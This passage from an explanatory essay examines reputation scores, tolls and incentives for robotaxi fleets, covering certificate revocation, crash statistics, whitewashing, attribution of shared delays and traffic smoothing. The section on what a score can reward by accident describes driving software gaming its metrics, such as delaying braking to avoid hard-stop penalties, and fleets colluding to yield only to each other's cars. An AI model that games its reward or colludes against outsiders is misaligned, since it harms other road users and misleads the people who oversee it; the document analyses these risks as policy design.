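The signature checks used in North America stop outsiders from posing as enrolled vehicles, but they don't verify that a message is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* points out that a hacked car with valid certificates can broadcast a false position and pass every check. Asavisanu and colleagues write that some systems rely on officials to review message logs by hand and take action. Until then, the car can keep misleading others.

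The main sanction is to revoke the car's certificates, but other vehicles have to receive notice of this. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that lists of revoked certificates need frequent updates, which use too much bandwidth for moving vehicles. Pseudonyms make the lists longer, because a car with 20 valid certificates may need 20 entries. Asavisanu and colleagues' certificates expire within 24 hours, so the authority can also refuse to issue new ones instead of relying entirely on a list. However, a car that hasn't received notice of a ban could keep trusting the offender for up to a day.

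Revoking a car's certificates also has a limited effect on how it drives. Other vehicles no longer trust its messages, but it can still refuse to let them merge.

The privacy conflict is milder for robotaxis than for private cars. Tracking a private car usually means tracking its main driver, whereas a robotaxi carries different people all day and often has its company's name painted on the door. A robotaxi could use one lasting identity without revealing much about any passenger if the public record left out where each trip began and ended.

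Human drivers would lose more privacy if robotaxi fleets kept records of discourteous drivers by number plate, as Templeton suggested. Pseudonyms in radio messages would not protect those drivers, because cameras can read the plate. A fleet would need to store where and when it saw each offender to support its complaint. It could limit the intrusion by deleting every plate not involved in an incident, but outsiders would have trouble checking that it did.

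### Would recordings be better evidence?

Some facts about driving are easier to verify from recordings than from radio messages. Cameras and other sensors can measure where a car was, how fast it was going and how large a gap it left. In Rathore and Griffith's scheme, vehicles already compare the position another car broadcasts with the position their own sensors measure. A recording also captures the event as it happens, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on a witness that arrived later. If both cars at a merge are robotaxis, the reviewer can check each car's log against the other's to detect a false one.

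A car's motives and alternatives are harder to judge. A log might show that the car on the main road closed a gap from 20 metres to 8 while the car on the ramp was signalling, but not whether it could have slowed down safely. A crash warning is easier to check because the road is either blocked or clear. The remedy may be to score only conduct that sensors can measure, such as speeding up to close a gap after another car has signalled. This would miss some inconsiderate driving but lead to fewer disputes.

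There may also be no neutral witness. Dozens of cars may pass a crash, but when one car refuses to let another into a gap, often only those two get a good view, and their operators may be rivals. Asavisanu and colleagues' majority check needs at least three vehicles that can see the same object. Operators can also choose what to submit. A company might upload every offence by a rival and none by its own cars, without editing any footage. Hardware that signs each recording as the car makes it would expose later editing, but not omissions. To catch those, an independent reviewer would need the power to demand the other car's log as well.

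Reviewing every complaint would cost far more than the offences do. If a person paid $30 an hour takes five minutes to watch a recording, each review costs $2.50, a hundred times the 2.5 cents the offender saved by refusing. Software could sort the recordings first, and people could check a random sample. If they checked one complaint in 100, a 3-cent charge would have to rise to $3 to deter as much, but an occasional wrong decision would still do a fleet little harm.

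## Whose reputation is it, and how much driving does it take to earn one?

Even after a reviewer confirms that a car refused to leave a gap, somebody has to decide whose record the refusal goes on. It could count against the car, the software version that was driving, the operator or, if the car is privately owned, an owner who chose a pushy driving mode. A reputation score works best when its consequences fall on whoever can change the car's behaviour.

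| Whose score | Who can change the conduct | Who bears the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The car | Its operator, by repairing or updating it | Whoever is riding in it |
| The software version | The engineers who release it | Every car that runs it |
| The operator | Its managers and engineers | The company |
| The owner who picks a mode | The owner, within the modes on offer | The owner |

Scoring each car works for human drivers because they mostly drive their own cars. But two robotaxis with the same software and working sensors should behave similarly at the same merge. If one has a worse record, it has probably driven on busier streets, had bad luck or developed a fault. A score for each car could help an operator find a misaligned camera, but penalising that car would mainly delay its passengers.

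The software version is the best guide to what a car will do at the next merge. But any penalty has to fall on the operator, which also controls things the version doesn't determine, such as how honestly it reports incidents and how well it trains its remote assistants. In November 2026, California closed the state's freeways to Waymo's entire fleet because of errors by four cars in Northern California. The closure covered the more than 1,000 cars that, according to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo runs in Los Angeles. It included cars that had made no errors, but they probably shared the fault.

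When a car has driving modes, its manufacturer and owner share responsibility for how it drives. Suppose a car refuses to let in 5% of merging drivers in "relaxed" mode and 20% in "hurry" mode. An owner who always picks "hurry" is responsible for the difference, but can't get the rate below 5%, and the manufacturer chose to offer "hurry". The car's log should therefore include the mode, so that the manufacturer can be held responsible for how each mode drives and the owner for how often they use "hurry".

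### How many miles without a death?

The choice of unit also determines how quickly evidence accumulates. Evidence about deaths accumulates very slowly because human drivers cause so few per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

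If the chance of a death in any mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The cars have to drive until a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

With the human rate for *F*, this gives about 275 million miles. One car driving 60,000 miles a year would need more than 4,500 years to cover that distance, but a fleet of 4,000 such cars would need about 14 months. The assumed 60,000 miles is a little high, since Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 54,000 miles a year for each of the 3,871 cars in its June recall.

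Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. A large operator can now cover the 275 million miles required if no one dies, but only after its cars are already carrying the public. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

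Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes longer still. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. A larger improvement is easier to detect. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, or between five and six years.

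Less severe harm is more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure. Showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

### Manners are quicker to measure

A refused merge is far more common than a crash. Suppose one driver refuses 5% of the drivers who need a gap and another refuses 10%. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. At those levels, the number of merges to observe for each driver is roughly

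*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. This comes to 432, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. In that many merges, the politer driver would refuse about 22 times and the ruder one about 44, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. In 20 merges, they would average one refusal and two, and the ruder driver could easily come out ahead.

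How long it takes to earn a reputation depends on whose reputation it is. The table below assumes that a private car meets two drivers a day who need a gap, that a robotaxi meets 20, and that participating cars witness one in 100 of these merges.

| Whose record | Witnessed merges per day | Time to reach 435 |
|---|---|---|
| One private car | 0.02 | 60 years |
| One robotaxi | 0.2 | 6 years |
| A fleet of 100 robotaxis | 20 | 22 days |
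| A fleet of 1,200 robotaxis | 240 | Under 2 days |

This is a strong argument for scoring fleets. It also weakens Templeton's idea of recording the number plates of selfish human drivers, because other cars would seldom see enough of any one driver to judge them fairly. Someone who cuts in front of robotaxis every morning on the same ramp would be an exception.

Mistakes by witnesses increase the number of merges needed. If witnesses misread one merge in ten, whether or not the car refused, the two drivers appear to refuse 14% and 18% of the time. Telling them apart then takes about 1,320 merges per driver.

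Insurers already score this kind of frequent behaviour. In usage-based insurance, a phone app or a device in the car records habits such as hard braking, and careful drivers get a discount. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) found that customers of one American insurer braked hard about 21% less often after six months in such a scheme, with no significant change in how far they drove. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman estimated that drivers became about 30% safer while an insurer was monitoring them.

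These are some of the most encouraging results for any driving score, though the customers had volunteered and may have been more willing than most to change. The incentive works because the driver also pays the premium. In a self-driving car, software controls the braking, so a discount can affect only which car or driving mode the owner chooses. An insurer that wanted smoother braking from a robotaxi fleet would have to charge the operator.

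### The same manners on a harder street

Two fleets can also get different scores for identical driving. Suppose both refuse 4% of merging drivers on quiet roads and 12% on busy ones, where it is harder to stop and let someone in. A fleet with three quarters of its merges on busy roads refuses 10% overall, while a fleet with only a quarter on busy roads refuses 6%. Comparing merges at similar places, times and traffic levels solves this, but each comparison then needs its own 435 observations, and a fleet with a few cars may never collect enough.

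Published crash records already have this problem. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) had reported three months earlier. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance on those streets would have been in about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while its cars were in about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,020 for human drivers and about 180 for Waymo's cars.

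The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, checked the record by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

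The two sets of results differ more within individual cities:

| | Waymo: injury crashes, up to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |

The Austin figure from IIHS covers too few miles to mean much. San Francisco is more instructive because the two analyses disagree about how often human drivers crash there. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues puts the rate at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report. The IIHS figure comes from police reports for the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's choice is probably fairer to a service that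 spent those years in the dense city. Still, the two benchmarks differ fivefold, so a score can depend heavily on which one is used, even when nobody disputes that the cars did well.

Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so its cars could look worse than they are if they do more night driving than people do. Empty cars make the record look better, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with no one in it. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag went off have fallen just as much.

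Some results are still too uncertain to use. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate per mile about 19% higher than for human drivers, but the true rate could be anything from about 60% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. With its longer record, Waymo now reports 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes. It doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have about a one-in-five chance of causing one or none.

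Neither analysis covers freeways, so drivers can't use them to judge the cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Both count crashes regardless of who was to blame, which makes sense for measuring public safety. But a score for manners has to distinguish a car that refuses to let another in from the car that needed the gap.

Insurance claims are closer to a measure of blame. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. But claims don't cover cases where a car only keeps somebody waiting on the ramp.

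IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers warn that the result may not hold in new cities or for other companies. They add that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't make a fleet safe.

### New software, old record

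An operator that corrects its software can reasonably ask people to stop judging its cars by the old version. But a new version can also be worse, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few per release for firm conclusions, and because recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the effect of the whole programme, but it is poorly suited to judging an update released last week.

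Suppose an operator keeps a release on the road for six weeks and drives 4 million miles a week. Even if the release were five times as deadly as human drivers, it would have about a 27% chance of driving those 24 million miles without a death. More common harms would reveal a bad release sooner. Over that distance, Waymo's cars would have about five serious-injury crashes at the human rate, while at their usual rate they would probably have none.

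In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's calculation with colleagues suggests it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, since nobody builds such a car without taking many precautions. Suppose that pre-release tests leave a 10% chance that the car is five times as deadly as human drivers, and a 90% chance that it is a fifth as deadly. After six weeks without a death, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls to about 3%. That is useful, but most of the confidence still comes from the tests. The researcher also notes that counting all the miles as relevant assumes the best case, in which nothing has changed.

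Giving every release a clean record would solve the problem for honest operators but create a worse one, because an operator with a bad score could erase it by changing a few lines of code and calling the result a new version. Shedding a bad reputation by taking a new identity is called whitewashing.

### What newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied whitewashing on the internet, where anyone can open a new account. If people trust newcomers, cheats can keep coming back under new names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation.

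Suppose a car at the merge saves 24 seconds by refusing other cars eight gaps before its record counts against it, and then changes its identity. If other cars refuse every newcomer its first three gaps, the car loses 36 seconds with each new identity, which is more than it saved. But every honest newcomer loses the same 36 seconds. Friedman and Resnick prove that this waste is hard to avoid in a model where many players with limited lifespans meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change identities. No equilibrium in the model sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment at first.

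The solution is to make identities expensive or permanent. Lecture slides on the paper, *Cheap Pseudonyms*, list both paying for identifiers and committing to keep one. This is easier with cars than with internet users, because a vehicle registration or an operating permit is hard to replace. Regulators would have to watch for a company that moves its fleet to a new subsidiary, but they could attach the record to the subsidiary's owner.

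Software versions are different because operators replace them often, and everyone benefits when a new version corrects a fault. If each release were treated as an untrusted newcomer, an operator would have a reason to delay corrections or save them up for one large update. A fee for each release would also discourage corrections if it were large enough to outweigh the benefit of escaping a bad score.

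A better rule would let a new release inherit the old score but replace it quickly with new evidence, so that the operator gets credit for a real correction within days. For example, the register could start the release at its predecessor's refusal rate, as if witnesses had already observed that rate over 435 merges. Suppose the old version refused 10% of merging drivers and the new one refuses 5%. With 240 witnessed merges a day, the score falls to 7.4% after two days and 5.8% after ten. If the operator has changed only the version number, the score stays at about 10%.

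This works for driving manners because evidence about them accumulates quickly. But no software release stays in use long enough to build a record on deaths that could replace the inherited one, so the operator has to carry that record from one version to the next. The operator's own record should also show how often it has released faulty software. Otherwise it could keep introducing faults and getting credit for removing them.

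A new company has no record. If a regulator demanded proof about its death rate before allowing a service, an entrant with 100 cars each driving 60,000 miles a year would need 46 years without a death, and it couldn't carry passengers in the meantime. Such a rule would protect the companies already operating. Kalra and Paddock favour pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The same 100 cars could establish a record of good manners in about three weeks, so a short period of reduced trust would do little harm to an honest newcomer.

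### Who should keep the record?

The operators have the most data and the strongest interest in how it looks. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and lets anyone download the figures behind its comparisons. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that it is the only major robotaxi operator to release this mileage. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but nobody can calculate crash rates from those reports without the mileage. A company with a poor rate has little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily.

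A register of refused merges would have the same weakness if it listed only refusals. A fleet that refused 500 of 10,000 merges is more considerate than one that refused 50 of 200, though its list is ten times as long. Whoever keeps the register therefore needs the power to demand the total number of merges, broken down by place and time.

A public body such as NHTSA is the obvious candidate, but NHTSA's crash database shows that collecting reports isn't enough. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents. They dropped about a quarter of those incidents for reasons such as being off public roads or involving a human driver. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions, and some descriptions entirely. The researchers want one main record per crash, limits on what companies can black out, compulsory mileage reports by month and place,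 and data that show whether a human was supervising.

A panel could settle disputes the way the three researchers did. All three classified the incidents, went with any classification that at least two of them chose, and discussed the cases where no two agreed. This made the judgments less dependent on one person, but they say reading reports by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. Using three reviewers would also triple the $2.50 cost of checking a merge.

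A large fleet would gain little from appealing single merges, since one wrong entry among thousands barely changes its score. An operator has more reason to challenge the scoring method, for example if the register counts cases in which its car was making way for an ambulance. A panel could check a random sample of entries and, if the complaint is right, correct the whole category. The panel should exclude rival operators, who gain when a competitor's score falls, and the agency that collects the charges.

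A private driver is in a weaker position, because two or three wrong entries could be the whole record. Drivers would need to be told about each entry, see the recording and have a person review it. Under American credit reporting rules, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, and must delete the entry if it can't verify it. A similar rule for driving would remove many accusations supported only by one fleet's report, including some true ones.

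## Why do incentives misfire when many vehicles interact?

Much of the delay on a busy road can't be traced to one car holding up another, as it can when a driver refuses to let someone merge. The physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues showed this by having about 20 people drive round a circular track with no junctions, lights or lane changes. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, but a jam still formed, after roughly ten minutes in the run described in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009). The jam travelled backwards round the circle at about the speed of a motorway jam.

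Such a jam, or "wave", grows out of small differences in speed. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts a moment later and has to brake a little harder, and so on until somebody stops. This happens only when the cars are close enough together. The track had no bottleneck, although some traffic engineers had believed that every jam was caused by one. None of the drivers did anything that police would ticket.

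Charging drivers for the delay they cause therefore requires a way to divide up a delay that many of them produced together.

### Three cars and one delay

The difference reward is one way to do this. For car *i* it is

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ,

where *G* is the score of the whole system, such as minus the total delay, and *G*₋ᵢ is what that score would have been without the car's action. Nothing car *i* does can change *G*₋ᵢ, so the car can raise its own reward only by raising *G*. A selfish program trained on this reward would serve everyone.

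Psarou and colleagues explain that researchers calculate *G*₋ᵢ either by removing the car or by replacing its action with a default one. In this invented example, the default is careful driving. Car A brakes for no reason, car B follows it too closely, and car C changes lane into the space just behind B. The table gives the total delay to the traffic behind them for each combination.

| Who drives badly | Delay (seconds) |
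|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| A only | 12 |
| B only | 0 |
| C only | 12 |
| A and B | 36 |
| A and C | 24 |
| B and C | 30 |
| All three | 60 |

If car A had driven carefully, the delay would have been 30 seconds instead of 60, so A's contribution is 30. By the same method, B's is 36 and C's is 24. The three contributions add up to 90 seconds, although the delay was only 60. The cars made one another's mistakes worse, so the method counts some of the delay more than once. B's tailgating, for example, would have delayed nobody if the other two had driven well.

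The contributions can also add up to less than the total delay. Suppose two robotaxis stop one behind the other in a single lane to let passengers out, and hold up traffic for 60 seconds. If either one had not been there, the other would still have blocked the lane for 60 seconds, so each has a contribution of zero. Scoring a fleet as a single party solves this if both vehicles belong to one operator, but not if they belong to rivals, since each rival can truthfully claim that its vehicle made no difference.

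A driver's Shapley value is the average of what that driver adds when the bad drivers are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. The drivers' values always add up to the total. In the order A, B, C, for example, A adds 12 seconds, and B and C add 24 each. Averaged over all six orders, A is responsible for 22 seconds, and B and C for 19 each. B had the largest contribution by the first method but now ties with C for the smallest.

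The Shapley value divides a charge more fairly, but it can give a worse incentive. Suppose keeping a proper distance would delay B by 25 seconds but save the traffic behind it 36 seconds. B ought to do it, and would if charged for all 36 seconds, but not if charged only for its Shapley share of 19.

It also takes far more computing, because it needs the delay for every combination of drivers. Three cars have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and 22 have about 4.2 million, so programs usually estimate it from a random sample of orders. The difference reward needs only one extra simulation per car, but these add up. In Psarou and colleagues' small network, ten cars choosing between two roads have 1,024 combinations of choices, so covering them all would take 10,240 extra runs. Their results also show that a delay can't simply be blamed on whichever car came first. One car lost 9.6 seconds to a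 car that set out after it, because the later car had priority where the roads met.

Nobody can rerun a real morning's traffic without one of the cars, so a simulation has to estimate what would have happened, and who pays can depend on its assumptions. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the circular-track experiment on a slightly larger track, and waves formed with both 21 and 22 cars. Removing one of the 22 drivers would probably not have prevented the wave, so by that comparison each driver contributed very little. But replacing one ordinary driver with an unusually smooth one nearly eliminated the wave, so by that comparison each driver was responsible for almost all of it.

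### The car that calms the traffic behind it

The smooth driver in those tests was a car with automatic speed control and a person steering. The other drivers were told to drive as they would in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. In the most successful test, with 21 cars, the controlled car held a set speed unless it got too close to the car ahead. The controlled car let the gap grow when the car ahead sped away, and when that car then stopped, it closed the gap instead of braking.

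The researchers tried several speeds. These are some of the results for all 21 cars together:

| Controlled car | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Set to 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| Set to 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| Set to 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| Set to 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 1,952 |

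At 7.5 metres per second, fuel use fell by 42.5% and traffic flow rose by 14.1%. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic and had to keep slowing down, which brought back a wave.

The best result lasted less than a minute, and an observer had to choose the speed. In a second test, a trained human driver holding a steady speed cut fuel use by 22%. In a third, a controller that calculated the speed automatically cut fuel use by 28% but also reduced traffic flow by 2.5%. The instruction to close gaps may also have made the waves worse than in ordinary traffic.

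A circular track also changes the incentive to drive smoothly. On a motorway, the benefit goes to strangers in the cars behind, but on a circular track it travels backwards round the circle and eventually reaches the car that provided it.

In November 2022, many of the same researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They modified the cruise control of 100 ordinary cars so that a central server suggested speeds and software in each car decided how to follow them (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). Some of that software had been trained in simulation with reinforcement learning (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). The team expected the cars to make up between 1% and 3% of the traffic.

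*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) measured how one of the 100 cars affected one wave. The variance of speeds (the square of their spread) was 52% lower over the first 400 metres behind the car than over the 1.4 kilometres ahead of it. It was 41% lower over 800 metres, 11% lower over 1,200 metres, and slightly higher over 1,400 metres. The wave continued two lanes away, where there was no controlled car, which makes it less likely that the wave near the car faded by itself, but a single wave is weak evidence. The controller could also switch off when another car cut in closely, and the driver then had to take over.

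Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) suggests that one car could influence up to 20 others, and a member of the team stressed that all vehicles on the road benefit. Because the benefits are shared so widely, nobody has much reason to buy the system. Suppose a driver who uses it to drive smoothly leaves a larger gap, which lets other cars cut in and costs that driver 4 cents' worth of time, while each of the 20 cars behind saves a cent in fuel. The 21 drivers gain 16 cents overall, but the one who bought the system is 4 cents worse off.

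Carmakers sell to the driver who would lose the 4 cents. Lee and colleagues note that the cruise control on the market is built mainly for safety and comfort rather than efficient traffic. It may even make traffic waves worse. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares human drivers with fleets using commercial adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead automatically. The automated fleets had almost the same average speed but used between 2.7 and 4.9 times as much fuel. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the fleets' typical acceleration in three of the four scenarios was about as strong as emergency braking.

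A road authority that paid cars to smooth traffic would run into the attribution problem again. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) simulated a line of 20 cars, in which one automated car cut the line's total fuel use by 16% and five cut it by 26%. The fifth car added only about half a percentage point. If the authority paid each of the five for the savings that would be lost without it, and each loss were about the same as the fifth car's contribution, the five together would be paid for less than 3 of the 26 points. Payments that low would correctly reflect how little a sixth car would add, but they may not cover the cost of the five.

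Someone would also have to measure the savings. The Nashville road has 276 cameras along 4.2 miles, or about 66 per mile, and few roads have anything close to that coverage. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses data from these cameras to reconstruct more than 500,000 vehicle paths through real waves.

### Cheaper to circle than to park

A charge on one behaviour can push cars into a worse one. *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) considers what a private self-driving car will do after dropping its owner in a city centre. The car can pay to park, park for free further out, go home, or cruise until its owner needs it again.

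By one estimate, an autonomous car can cruise instead of parking for about 50 cents an hour, including electricity and wear. Over an eight-hour working day, that would cost the owner $4, far less than a day's parking in most city centres. The owner has no reason to consider the road space the car takes up.

Congestion makes this problem worse, because most of the cost of cruising depends on distance. If a mile costs 25 cents, an hour of cruising costs $2.50 at 10 mph but only 50 cents at 2 mph. Empty cars therefore save money by going slowly, and they save more if other empty cars do the same. Millard-Ball uses game theory to argue that such cars have an incentive to create congestion together, even without communicating.

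A traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco suggests that about 2,000 self-driving cars cruising instead of parking could slow traffic there to less than 2 mph. The same study suggests that self-driving cars could more than double driving to, from and within dense city centres. Some of the increase would come from cars cruising or heading for distant parking spaces, and some from people who now take the bus because parking is expensive. These projections are for privately owned cars, so they depend heavily on how many owners would let their cars cruise or park far away.

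Millard-Ball expects cheap parking on the edge of the city to add to congestion, because it would make car trips even cheaper. He proposes charging for time spent on the street, whether the car is parked or moving, with a separate charge for distance or energy. If street space cost $3 an hour either way, cruising at 2 mph would cost $3.50 an hour and parking $3, so the car would park. A flat toll like New York's wouldn't have this effect.

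A robotaxi has less reason to cruise all day because it can look for another passenger instead of waiting for the last one, but it may still have to choose between stopping illegally at the kerb and circling the block. On the earlier assumptions, an illegal stop costs the operator about $2.30 in expected fines, while circling for four minutes costs $2 in lost earnings, at 50 cents a minute. Circling is already slightly cheaper, so if the city raised its fines without providing more places to stop, it might get fewer blocked bus lanes but more cars circling the block.

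### What a score can reward by accident

Operators and their software can also respond to an incentive by improving the measured number without improving what it is meant to represent. This is called metric gaming, and it doesn't require intent to cheat, because training raises whatever score the engineers chose.

On the circular track, when the controlled car was set to 6.5 metres per second, speeds were much more even and fuel use fell by about a quarter, but fewer cars got round than when there was a stop-and-go wave. An operator paid for steady speeds could therefore earn the money by slowing everyone down.

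Penalising hard braking could make a car more dangerous. Suppose its planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a collision and 1 point to a hard stop. The car brakes hard as soon as the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. If engineers raise the penalty for a hard stop to 50 points, perhaps because an insurer tracks hard stops, the car waits until the chance exceeds 5%. At 30 mph, it travels another 13 metres for each second it waits.

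There is no documented case of an insurance score that penalises hard braking causing a self-driving car to delay braking, but a wish to avoid unnecessary braking has had that effect. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking because the company was concerned about false alarms. A better score would penalise only the hard stops that nothing on the road justified, although somebody would have to review the recordings to identify them.

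Rewarding a car every time it yields could make it block traffic. Suppose the car gets 5 points for yielding and loses 3 for its own delay. It gains a net 2 points each time, so it will stop for every car on the ramp. If it lets in five cars while ten others queue behind it, the five save 60 seconds in total, but the 11 cars on the main road lose 165 seconds. This is conjecture, since no operator is known to train its cars on such a crude reward. The nearest documented case is Waymo's school-bus fault, which resulted from misplaced courtesy.

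When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked traffic while they waited at junctions for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that replies were slow because so many cars had sent requests at once. A single car waiting for help would have delayed few people, so a test that scored each car separately would probably have missed the problem.

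Pressure for short trips has the opposite effect. Passengers and operators both like shorter rides, and a planner that gives more weight to lost time accepts smaller gaps in traffic. The Wall Street Journal, in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), described robotaxis in San Francisco that had become much less timid. A Waymo manager told the newspaper that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city.

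The change in driving style is documented, but the claim that shorter trips were the motive is an inference. The company also had a legitimate reason for the change, because a car that hesitates at every junction delays the people behind it as well as its own passengers. To tell whether a robotaxi's assertive driving is useful or inconsiderate, a regulator would need to know how much time the cars around it lost, as well as how quickly its passengers arrived.

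Scoring several things at once makes gaming harder. Before the Nashville trial, Lee and colleagues simulated combinations of two versions of the central planner and 12 versions of the cars' software, measuring fuel use, average speed and the number of cars getting through across all traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, a good combination had to save fuel without reducing either of the other two measures. At a bottleneck it had to let more cars through, and on a clear road it had to make nothing worse. Software that saved fuel by making cars crawl would have failed. But these researchers wanted to find the flaws in their own software, whereas an operator paid by the score would have a reason to look for anything the score left out.

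### When one company owns much of the traffic

Larger fleets reduce some of these problems. When a private car cruises to avoid parking, it delays other people, but a large operator's empty cars also delay its own paying passengers. In the wave example, smoothing costs 4 cents and saves 20 followers a cent each, so an operator gains from smoothing if more than a fifth of those followers are its own cars.

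The right toll for an operator therefore depends on its share of the cars. On Pigou's two roads, the $15 toll charged each driver for delaying others by 30 minutes. If one operator ran 40% of the cars on the second road, 12 of those minutes would fall on its own cars, and a $9 toll would be enough to make it count the other 18. The full $15 would make it count the 12 minutes twice and keep too many of its cars off the road. A city would have trouble explaining why the biggest company should get a discount, and smaller rivals would object.

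The discount would also be a mistake if the operator could shift the delay onto other people. Jamróz and colleagues, cited by Psarou and colleagues, found that connected self-driving cars choosing their routes collectively can either benefit human drivers or systematically disadvantage them, depending on the goal their operator sets. An operator that counts only its own passengers' time can harm other drivers without intending to.

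Several operators can do this together. Suppose two fleets each make up 15% of traffic and agree to count each other's time as their own. These are the results for every 100 merges in which one of their cars is on the main road:

| Policy | Seconds lost by yielding | Seconds saved by the two fleets' cars on the ramp | Net gain to the two fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield to everyone | 300 | 360 | 60 |
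| Yield only to the two fleets | 90 | 360 | 270 |

Acting alone, either fleet would lose time by yielding to everyone, because only 15 of the 100 cars on the ramp would be its own. Under the agreement, yielding to everyone saves the fleets time, but yielding only to the two fleets' cars saves them more than four times as much. Outsiders then wait 840 seconds longer than they would if the fleets yielded to everyone. They can't retaliate effectively, since most are human drivers who have made no such agreement.

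Operators have less room for favouritism when their cars smooth stop-and-go waves, because the benefit goes to whoever is behind. They could still send their own cars out in convoys to get more of that benefit. Favouritism at merges should at least show up in the records. If a fleet makes room for 95% of its partners' cars and 40% of everyone else's at the same ramps and times of day, traffic conditions are unlikely to explain the difference.

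## Do rewards, punishments and reputation work on other AI agents?

Researchers can test incentives on a whole population of software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal. They have the agents play simple games, add a punishment or a reputation score, and see whether the agents' behaviour changes. The results also matter outside traffic because companies are starting to use such agents to buy, sell and negotiate.

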